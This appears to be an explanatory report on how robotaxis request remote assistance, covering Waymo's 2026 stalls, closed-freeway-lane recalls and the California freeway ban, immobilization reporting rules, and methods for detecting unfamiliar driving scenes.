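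Accounts differ on how many cars were affected and for how long. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that around a dozen were affected, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens stalled. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that people at the scene noticed cars sitting still for as long as 20 minutes. Witnesses quoted by NBC Palm Springs (2026) spoke of hours, and Entrepreneur reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours.

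Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of battery while idling. Neither this explanation nor KQED's article mentions requests for remote assistance. For many of the cars, a request would probably have achieved little, because an assistant can suggest a path but can't clear the traffic.

A robotaxi that waits correctly in a queue for hours becomes an obstacle if its battery runs out, and remote advice can't move it then. A detector that checks only whether the car is blocked now would miss this risk. To catch it, the detector would also have to compare the likely wait with the remaining charge, and alert someone while the car could still reach a side street.

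Some long stops happen because a robotaxi has already requested help and is waiting for a reply. At traffic lights that have lost power, a Waymo car may request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer. A better stuck detector would not shorten these stops, because the delay comes from the queue for a human assistant.

### When advice does not get the car moving

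If remote advice fails, somebody usually has to go to the car. In early December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street in San Francisco, then stopped and blocked a third. Waymo's roadside team recovered the vehicles and drove them manually back to the depot, according to a company statement in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

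A car with a flat battery may need a tow truck. Clark writes that on 4 July Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars and tow trucks took others away. The traffic that trapped the cars also delayed the rescuers. According to Trock, Waymo's employees and the local authorities, in particular the fire department, took several hours to get into the jam and clear the vehicles.

Field recovery is therefore slowest when many cars are stuck in one place, which is also when clearing them is most urgent for the city. This strengthens the case for asking early, because a late request can leave a car where no recovery crew can reach it, while an unneeded one typically takes an assistant a few seconds. Tesla's last resort, driving the car remotely, avoids the wait for a crew but would not help a car that has an empty battery or is surrounded by traffic.

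The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* now requires a company applying for a driverless testing permit to describe what it will do when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for what. The company's plan for emergency crews must explain how they can drive or otherwise remove the vehicle from the active part of the road, and how to arrange a tow.

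### What California requires companies to report

The rules adopted in April 2026 also added a requirement to report "vehicle immobilizations". A draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the term for a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless vehicle cannot continue without human intervention. Companies that test driverless vehicles must report these stops every month, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. For vehicles in commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires quarterly reports with the same contents, starting with the first full quarter after the rules take effect. A company with no immobilizations must report that too.

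For each immobilisation, the company has to give:

- the date, time, coordinates, vehicle identification number and speed limit
- how many minutes the vehicle stood before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it
- whether the ADS, remote assistance or something else had tried to move it first
- how it finally left the lane, for example by a remote assistant's command, with a first responder or company employee at the wheel, or on a tow truck
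- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks
- whether other vehicles of the same company were immobilised and blocking a lane within 50 metres at the same time.

The last item would capture clusters like Cruise's. The question about earlier attempts should show whether remote assistance contributed to the stop, which most press accounts omit.

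However, the form has no field for when the vehicle sent a request or when a remote assistant replied. The regulator could see that a stop lasted 50 minutes and how it ended, but not whether the software took 45 minutes to detect the problem or the tow truck took 45 minutes to arrive. The form also has no field for the cause of the stop, although the same rules require a plain-language explanation when a test driver has to take over because of a system failure.

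The Public Utilities Commission's data on stoppage events should include shorter episodes, in which remote advice was enough to get the car moving. But Waymo treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential. It voluntarily released its figures for the blackout, but said this did not waive its claim to keep the rest private.

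## Why do roadworks and outdated maps lead to requests, and why are they sometimes missed?

A row of cones can make a robotaxi stop and request help. But in about two dozen cases in 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones and kept driving. Both outcomes depend on how the software handles a road that no longer matches its map.

### The map as an expectation

Many robotaxis carry a detailed map of every street they serve. It records the positions of lane lines, kerbs, stop lines, signs and traffic lights, often to within centimetres, as well as speed limits and which lane leads where. The car works out its position by matching what its cameras and laser scanners detect to the map. It can then use the map to predict what lies ahead, including things its sensors can't detect, such as a stop line under snow or a traffic light behind a lorry.

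When a road crew changes the street, some of the map's predictions become wrong. The software can compare each mapped feature with what the sensors currently detect, but most mismatches could also be caused by something other than a change to the road.

| Feature | Evidence that the road has changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | The paint lies to one side of the mapped line, or there are two sets of lines | Worn paint, glare, a wet surface |
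| Signs | A sign that is not on the map, or none where the map has one | A lorry hides the sign, or carries one on its back |
| Cones and barriers | Any at all, because the map does not normally include them | A crew has left them behind or stacked them at the roadside |
| Kerbs | A solid edge where the mapped lane continues | A parked trailer, a heap of snow |

Comparing several features helps rule out some of these explanations. If the lane lines, kerbs and buildings all seem to have moved 30 centimetres to the left, the car has probably misjudged its own position, but if only the lane lines have moved, someone has probably repainted them.

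Cones are the easiest change to detect, but they are among the hardest to interpret because the map doesn't show how they should be arranged. The car has to work out from their positions which lane they close, so an unusual pattern, as in Waymo's example of a construction site, can lead to a request even when the car has detected every cone correctly.

### Update, reroute or ask

A mismatch between the map and the road can lead to a map update, a new route or a request for remote assistance. The choice depends mainly on how long the change will last and how close the car is to it.

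A **map update** suits lasting changes, such as a redesigned junction. One car reports the difference, the company checks it, and the whole fleet receives the corrected map. A company can also use its maps to restrict where cars go. After its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo updated its vehicle maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy, which all affected vehicles had received by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

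Rerouting the car is often better when the company knows about a closure in advance, because the car turns off before it reaches the cones and doesn't have to interpret them.

A request is most useful when the car is already close to a change in the road and can't tell what it means. In Fairfield and colleagues' patent, a human can tell the car that an unexpected stop sign is permanent and missing from the map. That answer also gives the company a reason to correct its map.

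If a vehicle requested help at every apparent mismatch with its map, it would make many unneeded requests, because real changes are rare. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 differs from the map, and a detector catches 95% of real changes but also raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged stretches. Over 100,000 stretches, it would detect 95 of the 100 real changes and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If a second vehicle's detector also raised an alarm at the same place, the chance of a real change would rise to 90%.

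That calculation assumes that the two cars make independent mistakes, but low sun or a wet road could mislead both. Still, a company correcting its map can wait for more cars to pass. The first car to reach new roadworks has to decide within seconds, without reports from other cars, but a remote assistant can give it a second opinion.

Detectors are also hard to train because real changes are rare. In *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays searched months of driving by a fleet of automated vehicles in six North American cities for places where the map had become wrong. They still had to train their detectors on simulated changes, which they made by altering the map so that it no longer matched the sensor data. These detectors could also find real changes. Simulated changes take little effort to make, but a deleted lane line is much easier to simulate than everything a road crew might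 do with cones, signs and parked trucks.

The faster a car is travelling, the less time it has to get help from a remote assistant. At 65 mph, it covers 145 metres in the five seconds that an answer might take. On a freeway, the software therefore has to recognise a closure from a long way off for an answer to arrive in time. This makes it more useful to know about planned closures in advance on a freeway than on a city street, where a car can stop at the cones and request help.

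### Motional's fall from 90% to 6%

Software can also learn to handle an obstacle without help. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026. The company credits better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. It does not define the category, which could include cones and barriers as well as badly parked vans.

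Both figures are shares of all remote interactions, not rates per mile or per trip. A share can fall because other kinds of request have become more common.

| Requests per 10,000 miles (invented numbers) | Obstacles | Everything else | Total | Obstacle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 2026, if other requests stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 | 6% |
| 2026, if other requests rose tenfold | 6.4 | 100 | 106.4 | 6% |

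In the last row, the cars request help slightly more often than in 2022, perhaps because they have moved to busier streets, even though obstacles have almost stopped being a problem. Other requests would have had to become 141 times as common for the rate of obstacle requests to stay the same. That is hard to believe, so Motional's cars very probably request help with obstacles less often than they did. Motional did not give Markey the number of requests per mile or per trip, so it is unknown whether the cars request help less often overall.

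Fewer requests also don't prove better driving, because a car that confidently steers into the closed lane sends no request either.

### Thirteen freeway incidents in spring 2026

Waymo's cars took the closed lane several times that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, covers thirteen cases.

The first six cases were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Road crews had planned these works in advance, so the closures could in principle have been in the cars' maps or routing data before the trips began. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures to improve its awareness of closures and response to them.

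Despite these measures, on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation automated driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human on board. That figure includes every vehicle with the software, whether or not it had entered a closed lane.

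The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the Bay Area cars with his fiancée. He told the television station KPIX that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, then accelerated down the construction lane to about 70 mph, towards what the couple thought were trucks and police. "No one was picking up," he said. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area, where a company representative called it.

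Slade's account suggests that the couple could not reach anyone while the car was in the closed lane, but it doesn't establish whether the car had sent its own request. The recall report does not mention requests in any of the thirteen cases.

### Why neither cause need produce a request

According to Waymo's report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The report does not assign a cause to each of the seven Bay Area cars.

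If the software doesn't recognise a roadworks zone, it can't detect that the road no longer matches the map. It may miss a closure sign altogether, or detect the cones but treat them as separate objects beside an ordinary lane. The planner then treats the lane as open and the map as correct, so it doesn't request assistance.

The other cause is that the planner gives too little weight to the closure, even though the software may have detected the cones and interpreted them correctly. Suppose the planner gives each option a risk score and chooses the lowest (the numbers here are invented). A lorry is merging from the right, so staying in the lane scores 8 and braking hard scores 6. Driving between the cones into the empty closed lane scores only 3. Because this is the lowest score by a clear margin, the planner chooses the closed lane without requesting help. With a proper score for that lane,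 say 20, the car would have braked.

A car is occasionally right to enter a closed lane, for example if that is the only way to avoid a crash, so its planner can't always treat cones as impassable. But the car should then slow down and find a way out. Waymo's report instead describes cars that could continue through construction zones "at speed".

Once the car is in the closed lane, the usual signs of trouble may also be missing. A detector that looks for a lack of progress would not trigger, because the car can keep moving in an empty lane. The planner also has a feasible path ahead until the car reaches the workers or their equipment.

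Missed closures can also affect a whole fleet. If the first car detects that a ramp is closed, it can warn the cars behind it so they can take another route. If it misses the closure, the next car arrives without a warning and with the same map and software. This may partly explain why five cases happened on a single day in Phoenix and seven on a single day in the Bay Area, although Waymo has not disclosed how many separate closures were involved.

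### What the June remedy added

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June. According to the recall report, the update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down, and respond better to emergency vehicles, when they detect that they may be in such a zone. Separate operational changes were meant to keep cars out of planned roadworks.

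Waymo also made more remote assistance available if a car does enter a freeway construction zone. The first version of the report, which NHTSA dates 17 June, listed only planned software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July adds remote assistance but does not specify whether the car requests help automatically, whether staff can initiate contact, or what they can tell the car to do.

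A car that automatically asked for help whenever it might be in a construction zone would be following a fixed rule, like the triggers in Fairfield and colleagues' patent. The rule would apply even when the planner is confident, so it could help with the problem of misplaced priorities. It would help less when the software fails to recognise the zone, unless the software needs less evidence to decide that the car "may be" in a zone than to keep the car out of one. The rule is more useful if the car also slows down, because the remote assistant then has time to answer before the car reaches the workers.

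### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's robotaxis kept entering closed lanes after the remedy. Citing the new recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. In the three incidents after the update, cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

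California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also describes a group of three cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Either there were two such groups within a week or one of the dates is wrong. If they were the same cars, the date matters because they would not yet have had the update on 5 November but should have had it on 9 November.

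On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a rolling road block, also called a traffic break in California, with no cones or construction zone. In a rolling road block, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can remove debris or deal with a crash further ahead, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The robotaxi tried to pass. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, Rivers writes. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

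A rolling road block is especially difficult for a system that compares the road with a map, because the lane lines, signs and kerbs all match the map and only the behaviour of the police cars shows that the road is closed. Software that treats a patrol car like any other slow vehicle may classify overtaking as safe if there is a gap beside it. Press accounts of the incident do not mention a request for remote assistance, and Waymo has not explained why the car tried to get past.

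On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, a decision that became public on 17 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Department spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He added that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May.

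Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company said it had temporarily restricted the other markets to "evaluate our performance". Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

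### Two more recalls

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, across both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

The closed-lane recall, 26E086, covers unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. The defect, as described, closely resembles the one in the June recall, so the extra remote assistance introduced that summer evidently did not solve the problem of cars continuing to drive in closed lanes. It is unclear whether the cars failed to request help or requested it and received it too late.

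The recall for manually controlled junctions followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car apparently moved off when it lost sight of the officer.

At the junction, the software seems to have dropped a temporary instruction that still applied. This is almost the reverse of the outdated-map problem at roadworks, where the software can rely for too long on stored information that is no longer true. A car that can no longer detect the officer could stay where it is and send a request to a remote assistant to check whether the instruction still holds, but only if its software has stored the instruction. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

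Waymo had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes by 30 November. It is keeping its driverless cars off freeways until it has one, which removes the risk but doesn't help the software recognise closures. The DMV will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that Waymo must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the department has set no timetable.

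## How can driving software tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

If a planner scores a closed lane well above its other options, those scores will not trigger a request for help. A separate detector could trigger one by measuring how much the current scene differs from scenes the software is known to handle. The method in Fairfield and Herbach's patent on low-confidence situations depends on a reliable measure of this kind.

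Researchers call a scene out-of-distribution if it is unlike a model's training data. The model's outputs may be unreliable in such scenes, so researchers have proposed many detectors for them. Some kinds of unfamiliarity are much easier to detect than others.

### Unfamiliar objects and misleading contexts

An elephant on the road is an unfamiliar object. Few driving datasets contain one, so the software may give several labels similar scores or find no good match. A truck carrying traffic lights is a different problem because both objects are familiar, and the software may identify each correctly.

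Familiar things can appear in a combination that misleads driving software. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies. It introduces them with a Tesla whose display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The lights were real, but they were switched off and on the back of a truck. Another example is a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard, which has made cars brake unnecessarily.

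Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, formally define an anomalous scene. Let R(a, b) be the relationship between two objects in the scene, and let C be the set of relationships that make sense on a road. The scene is anomalous if R(a, b) is outside C for at least one pair of objects. For example, C includes "traffic light above junction" but not "traffic light carried on truck". Nobody can write out all of C, so a detector needs some general knowledge of how roads work.

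A trigger based on low confidence may catch the elephant, but it will miss the billboard if the software is confident that the pictured stop sign is a real one.

### Five ways to score a scene

Most detectors compute a single number from the scene and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ in what they measure.

**Confidence scores** use the output of the model that classifies objects. For each class k, such as car or pedestrian, the model produces a raw score z_k. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to one:

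p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The simplest measure of doubt is 1 minus the largest share. Its weakness is that softmax only compares the known classes with each other. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 12, 4 and 3 for one object, and 2, −6 and −7 for another. The evidence for the second object is much weaker, but the largest share is 99.95% in both cases. The energy score keeps this difference:

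E = −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The energy is about −12 for the first object and −2 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. This measure still fails when the model produces high raw scores for something new, or when it correctly recognises a stop sign that doesn't apply.

**Distance in feature space** uses an earlier stage of the network, where a list of numbers f, called features, represents the image. Engineers record the features of many ordinary scenes and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new scene is then given by

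D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary scenes vary little. Other versions measure the distance to the most similar stored scene. These scores rise for anything that looks different, so a harmless street with unusual buildings can score higher than a dangerous one that looks ordinary.

**Disagreement within an ensemble** requires several networks, trained separately for the same task. If M networks give the probabilities p_1 to p_M that an object is a pedestrian, with mean p̄, their disagreement is the variance

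V = (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

Networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. But they usually learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. Running M networks also takes about M times as much computing as running one. SCOD, a method that needs less computing, estimates how uncertain a single network's predictions are, given its training data.

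**Reconstruction error** comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. The error is the squared difference between the two, ‖x − x̂‖². Since the network has learned to rebuild only familiar images, a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. However, the error may be small for a plain white trailer across the road, which is easy to rebuild, and large for an ordinary street full of leaves and railings.

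A newer, related method uses a world model, which predicts future camera images. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncertainty of those predictions to measure how novel a planned path is. The system uses this measure to choose what to practise in training, not to raise an alarm on the road.

**Consistency checks** compare sources that ought to agree. If a camera puts a pedestrian 20 metres away and a laser scanner measures 35 metres, the difference can be divided by the usual disagreement σ:

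r = |d_camera − d_laser| / σ

With a σ of 1 metre, r is 15, so at least one sensor is almost certainly wrong. A check over time predicts where each object should be in the next frame and looks for objects that jump or vanish. The map comparison used at roadworks is similar. These checks fail when all the sources lead to the same wrong interpretation. A check over time might catch the traffic lights on the truck, because real ones don't move along the road, but it would miss a stop sign on a billboard, which stays still like a real one.

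Out-of-distribution detection covers only part of what can go wrong. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that runtime monitors also check the sensor data, the context, the data flow and the model itself, including its delays.

### A language model as the detector

Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a large language model could supply the missing knowledge of context. They built 69 driving cases in the CARLA simulator, including billboards with stop signs, trucks carrying traffic lights, and an aeroplane or an elephant in the next lane. The anomalies made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway.

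Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of descriptions, such as "traffic light on a truck". The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether anything on the list could confuse a self-driving car. The team compared this method with SCOD and a Mahalanobis-type detector on the same scenes. They also tested how well each method caught plain perception errors, such as a mislabelled object.

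| Detector | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms in that test | Perception errors caught | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis-type | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model was much better at recognising misleading contexts but useless for perception errors, where it raised alarms more often on correct detections than on wrong ones. This makes sense because it received only a list of objects and could not check the list against the image. SCOD did well on perception errors, but only after the team loosened its threshold so far that nearly half of its checks on correct detections produced an alarm.

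The first test scored detectors generously, counting an anomaly as caught if the detector raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view. The team counted false alarms check by check, though, and at two checks a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average. Lucky alarms don't explain the language model's lead, because the Mahalanobis-type detector had almost the same false alarm rate and caught only about half as many anomalies.

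Many of the language model's errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the team supplied correct descriptions instead, the language model detected every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

### A fast alarm and a slow second opinion

Reasoning in words takes time, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the task in two. A fast detector flags unusual scenes, and a language model then assesses only those for danger.

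The fast detector turns a description of each scene into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and compares it with stored embeddings e_i from ordinary operation. In its simplest form, the score is

s = −max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

The score is the negative of the scene's similarity to the closest stored scene, so a higher score means a less familiar scene. The team scored each stored scene against all the others and set the threshold so that 95% of the scores fell at or below it. About 5% of ordinary scenes therefore raise an alarm.

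On a drone's small computer, the fast stage took about 0.05 seconds per image. GPT-4, reasoning step by step over the network, took almost 19 seconds on average, and a faster OpenAI model took about 3. The planner allows for this delay by keeping several safe plans open, such as landing in a field or a car park, until the answer is due, which in practice slows the drone down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. With a planner that ignored the delay, it reached it in only 23%.

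A remote assistant could replace the slow language model. Like GPT-4, a human needs seconds to answer, so a robotaxi could slow down at the first alarm and plan a path that keeps both stopping and continuing possible until the reply arrives.

The driving tests also exposed a weakness in one version of the fast detector, which worked directly on camera images using an image model called CLIP. It caught 86% of the simulated anomalies with 5% false alarms, but its stored scenes included ordinary views from the same routes on which the anomalies appeared. Without those routes in the store, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the detector treated streets that the car had not driven before as anomalies. A robotaxi company expanding to a new city would face the same problem on a much larger scale. The versions that compared descriptions of objects did not react to changes in appearance in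 this way, although their main driving results assumed a perfect list of objects.

### Learning from past failures

A detector can also learn to predict failures without measuring novelty. *Introspective Perception* (2016) described a model that learned which images would give a drone bad estimates of the safe flight paths. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a similar model on the differences between a driving model's manoeuvres and those of human drivers.

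In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order, to predict disengagements, the moments when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. BMW supplied three months of data from its research vehicles. The network learned to distinguish the last ten seconds or less before a disengagement from uneventful driving. Its only inputs were the car's own state, such as its speed and steering, and the number of detected objects. It was more than 80% accurate at predicting disengagements up to seven seconds ahead, which could be long enough for a remote assistant to answer.

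A later version, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), added a second network for camera images and averaged the two predictions. Accuracy in predicting failures seven seconds ahead rose to more than 85%, with a false positive rate of 20%. The camera network recognised generally difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds early, while the state data showed sudden braking or swerving just before a failure.

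The method needs no access to the driving software, but it can learn only from problems that somebody noticed. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the data contained about 2,500 takeovers, and the system recognises only the kinds of situation that have occurred before. If a test driver never had to take over at a closed freeway ramp, the network has no example showing that such ramps are a problem.

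### Vision-language monitors in 2025 and 2026

With vision-language models, which take images as well as text, software no longer needs a separate list of objects. Brusnicki and colleagues asked more than 30 of these models whether single photographs from a collection of unusual real road scenes were anomalous. When asked one plain question, the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85% of the time but missed 30% of the anomalies. Another Gemini model caught many more when it first described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately.

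The team then used this procedure to label thousands of images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a small open model on the labeled images. The model caught 90.8% of the anomalies in a balanced test set, with an accuracy of 93.8%. It took about 0.08 seconds per image, so speed is no longer the main obstacle for single photographs. The team left video for later work, although many dangerous situations only become clear over time.

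In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 224 video clips of the kind that British learner drivers use to practise for the hazard perception test. The model took about half a second per check and caught 77% of the hazards, but it raised an alarm on 84 of 180 ordinary clips, and only 38% of its alarms were correct. They write that the system meets their goal of 80% precision, but that result comes from still images of road damage and doesn't apply to the video test.

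Compressing the model to run faster can also ruin its hazard detection without any obvious sign. One 4-bit format worked about as well as the alternative on still images but caught only 10.6% of the hazards on video. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the three versions tested because it raised few false alarms.

A monitor can judge the car's actions as well as the scene. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), from the same New York group as Runwal, describes a monitor that watches the early part of a clip and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, stopping for a stop sign on a billboard is an anomaly, because the car should have driven past it.

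On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a single question about the video, but its false alarm rate was 12% rather than 7%. One variant caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the type of error that sent Waymo's cars into closed lanes. That variant also took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, during which a car at 65 mph would travel about 1.4 kilometres. A much faster version could still be useful on a freeway, where it might request assistance after the car had entered a closed lane but before it reached the workers.

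### Monitoring end-to-end planners

Some newer driving systems use one large model to plan a path directly from camera images, with no separate list of objects or lanes to check. How familiar the images look may be a poor predictor of how well such a model will drive.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this on VAD, an end-to-end planner, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They counted a planned path as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from a human driver's path over three seconds, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 for random guessing).

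| Information used by the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the front camera's features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the features in a bird's-eye view | 0.526 |
| The planner's internal features, with training on past failures | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, driving command and planned path, with training on past failures | 0.900 |

Novelty was nearly useless here. A simple monitor that used only the car's motion, instructions and plan did best, and adding the planner's internal features didn't improve it. This supports Kuhn and colleagues' choice to treat the car as a black box.

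The result is less impressive for safety than it seems, because the planned path itself gives a lot of information about whether it will differ from a human's. A car that turns, for example, is more likely to differ than one that drives straight. When Advani and colleagues instead used the same type of monitor to predict which paths would pass within a metre of another road user, its AUROC fell to 0.703. Novelty worked better on another task, mapping lanes from camera images, where its AUROC reached 0.729. A company would therefore have to test a detector on its own software and on the failures it cares about.

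Some end-to-end models also state their reasoning in words before they plan a path, which allows a new kind of consistency check. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), human annotators examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path, including one whose path turned left into the kerb.

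Of the paths that contradicted a reliable explanation, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. A mismatch would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a request. But the check can't help if the explanation and the path share the same mistake, such as when a model describes a closed lane as open and then drives into it. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes to cover many different situations, so the percentages don't show how often these errors occur in everyday driving.

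### From a score to an alarm

Whatever the score measures, somebody has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing it so that the detector misses at most a set share of dangerous scenes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems for drivers and robots. Their requirement is

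P(alarm | dangerous scene) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the highest acceptable miss rate. In a simple version, with higher scores for more alarming scenes, it works as follows:

1. Collect n dangerous scenes that the detector has not trained on, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ε(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new scene scores at or above the threshold.

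With 99 dangerous scenes and a miss rate of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next dangerous scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The detector misses the scene only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%.

This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works. It needs only about 1/ε examples, where ε is the chosen miss rate, so a 5% miss rate takes about 20. That is a great advantage when dangerous scenes are rare. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a monitor calibrated on 50 unsafe simulated flights at a time stayed below the chosen miss rate.

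A poor scoring method can also meet the requirement, but only by raising far too many alarms. If the fifth-lowest score among the dangerous scenes is also low for ordinary traffic, most ordinary traffic will exceed the threshold. A company can instead calibrate on ordinary scenes to limit false alarms, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does for robots, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on how many dangerous scenes the detector misses.

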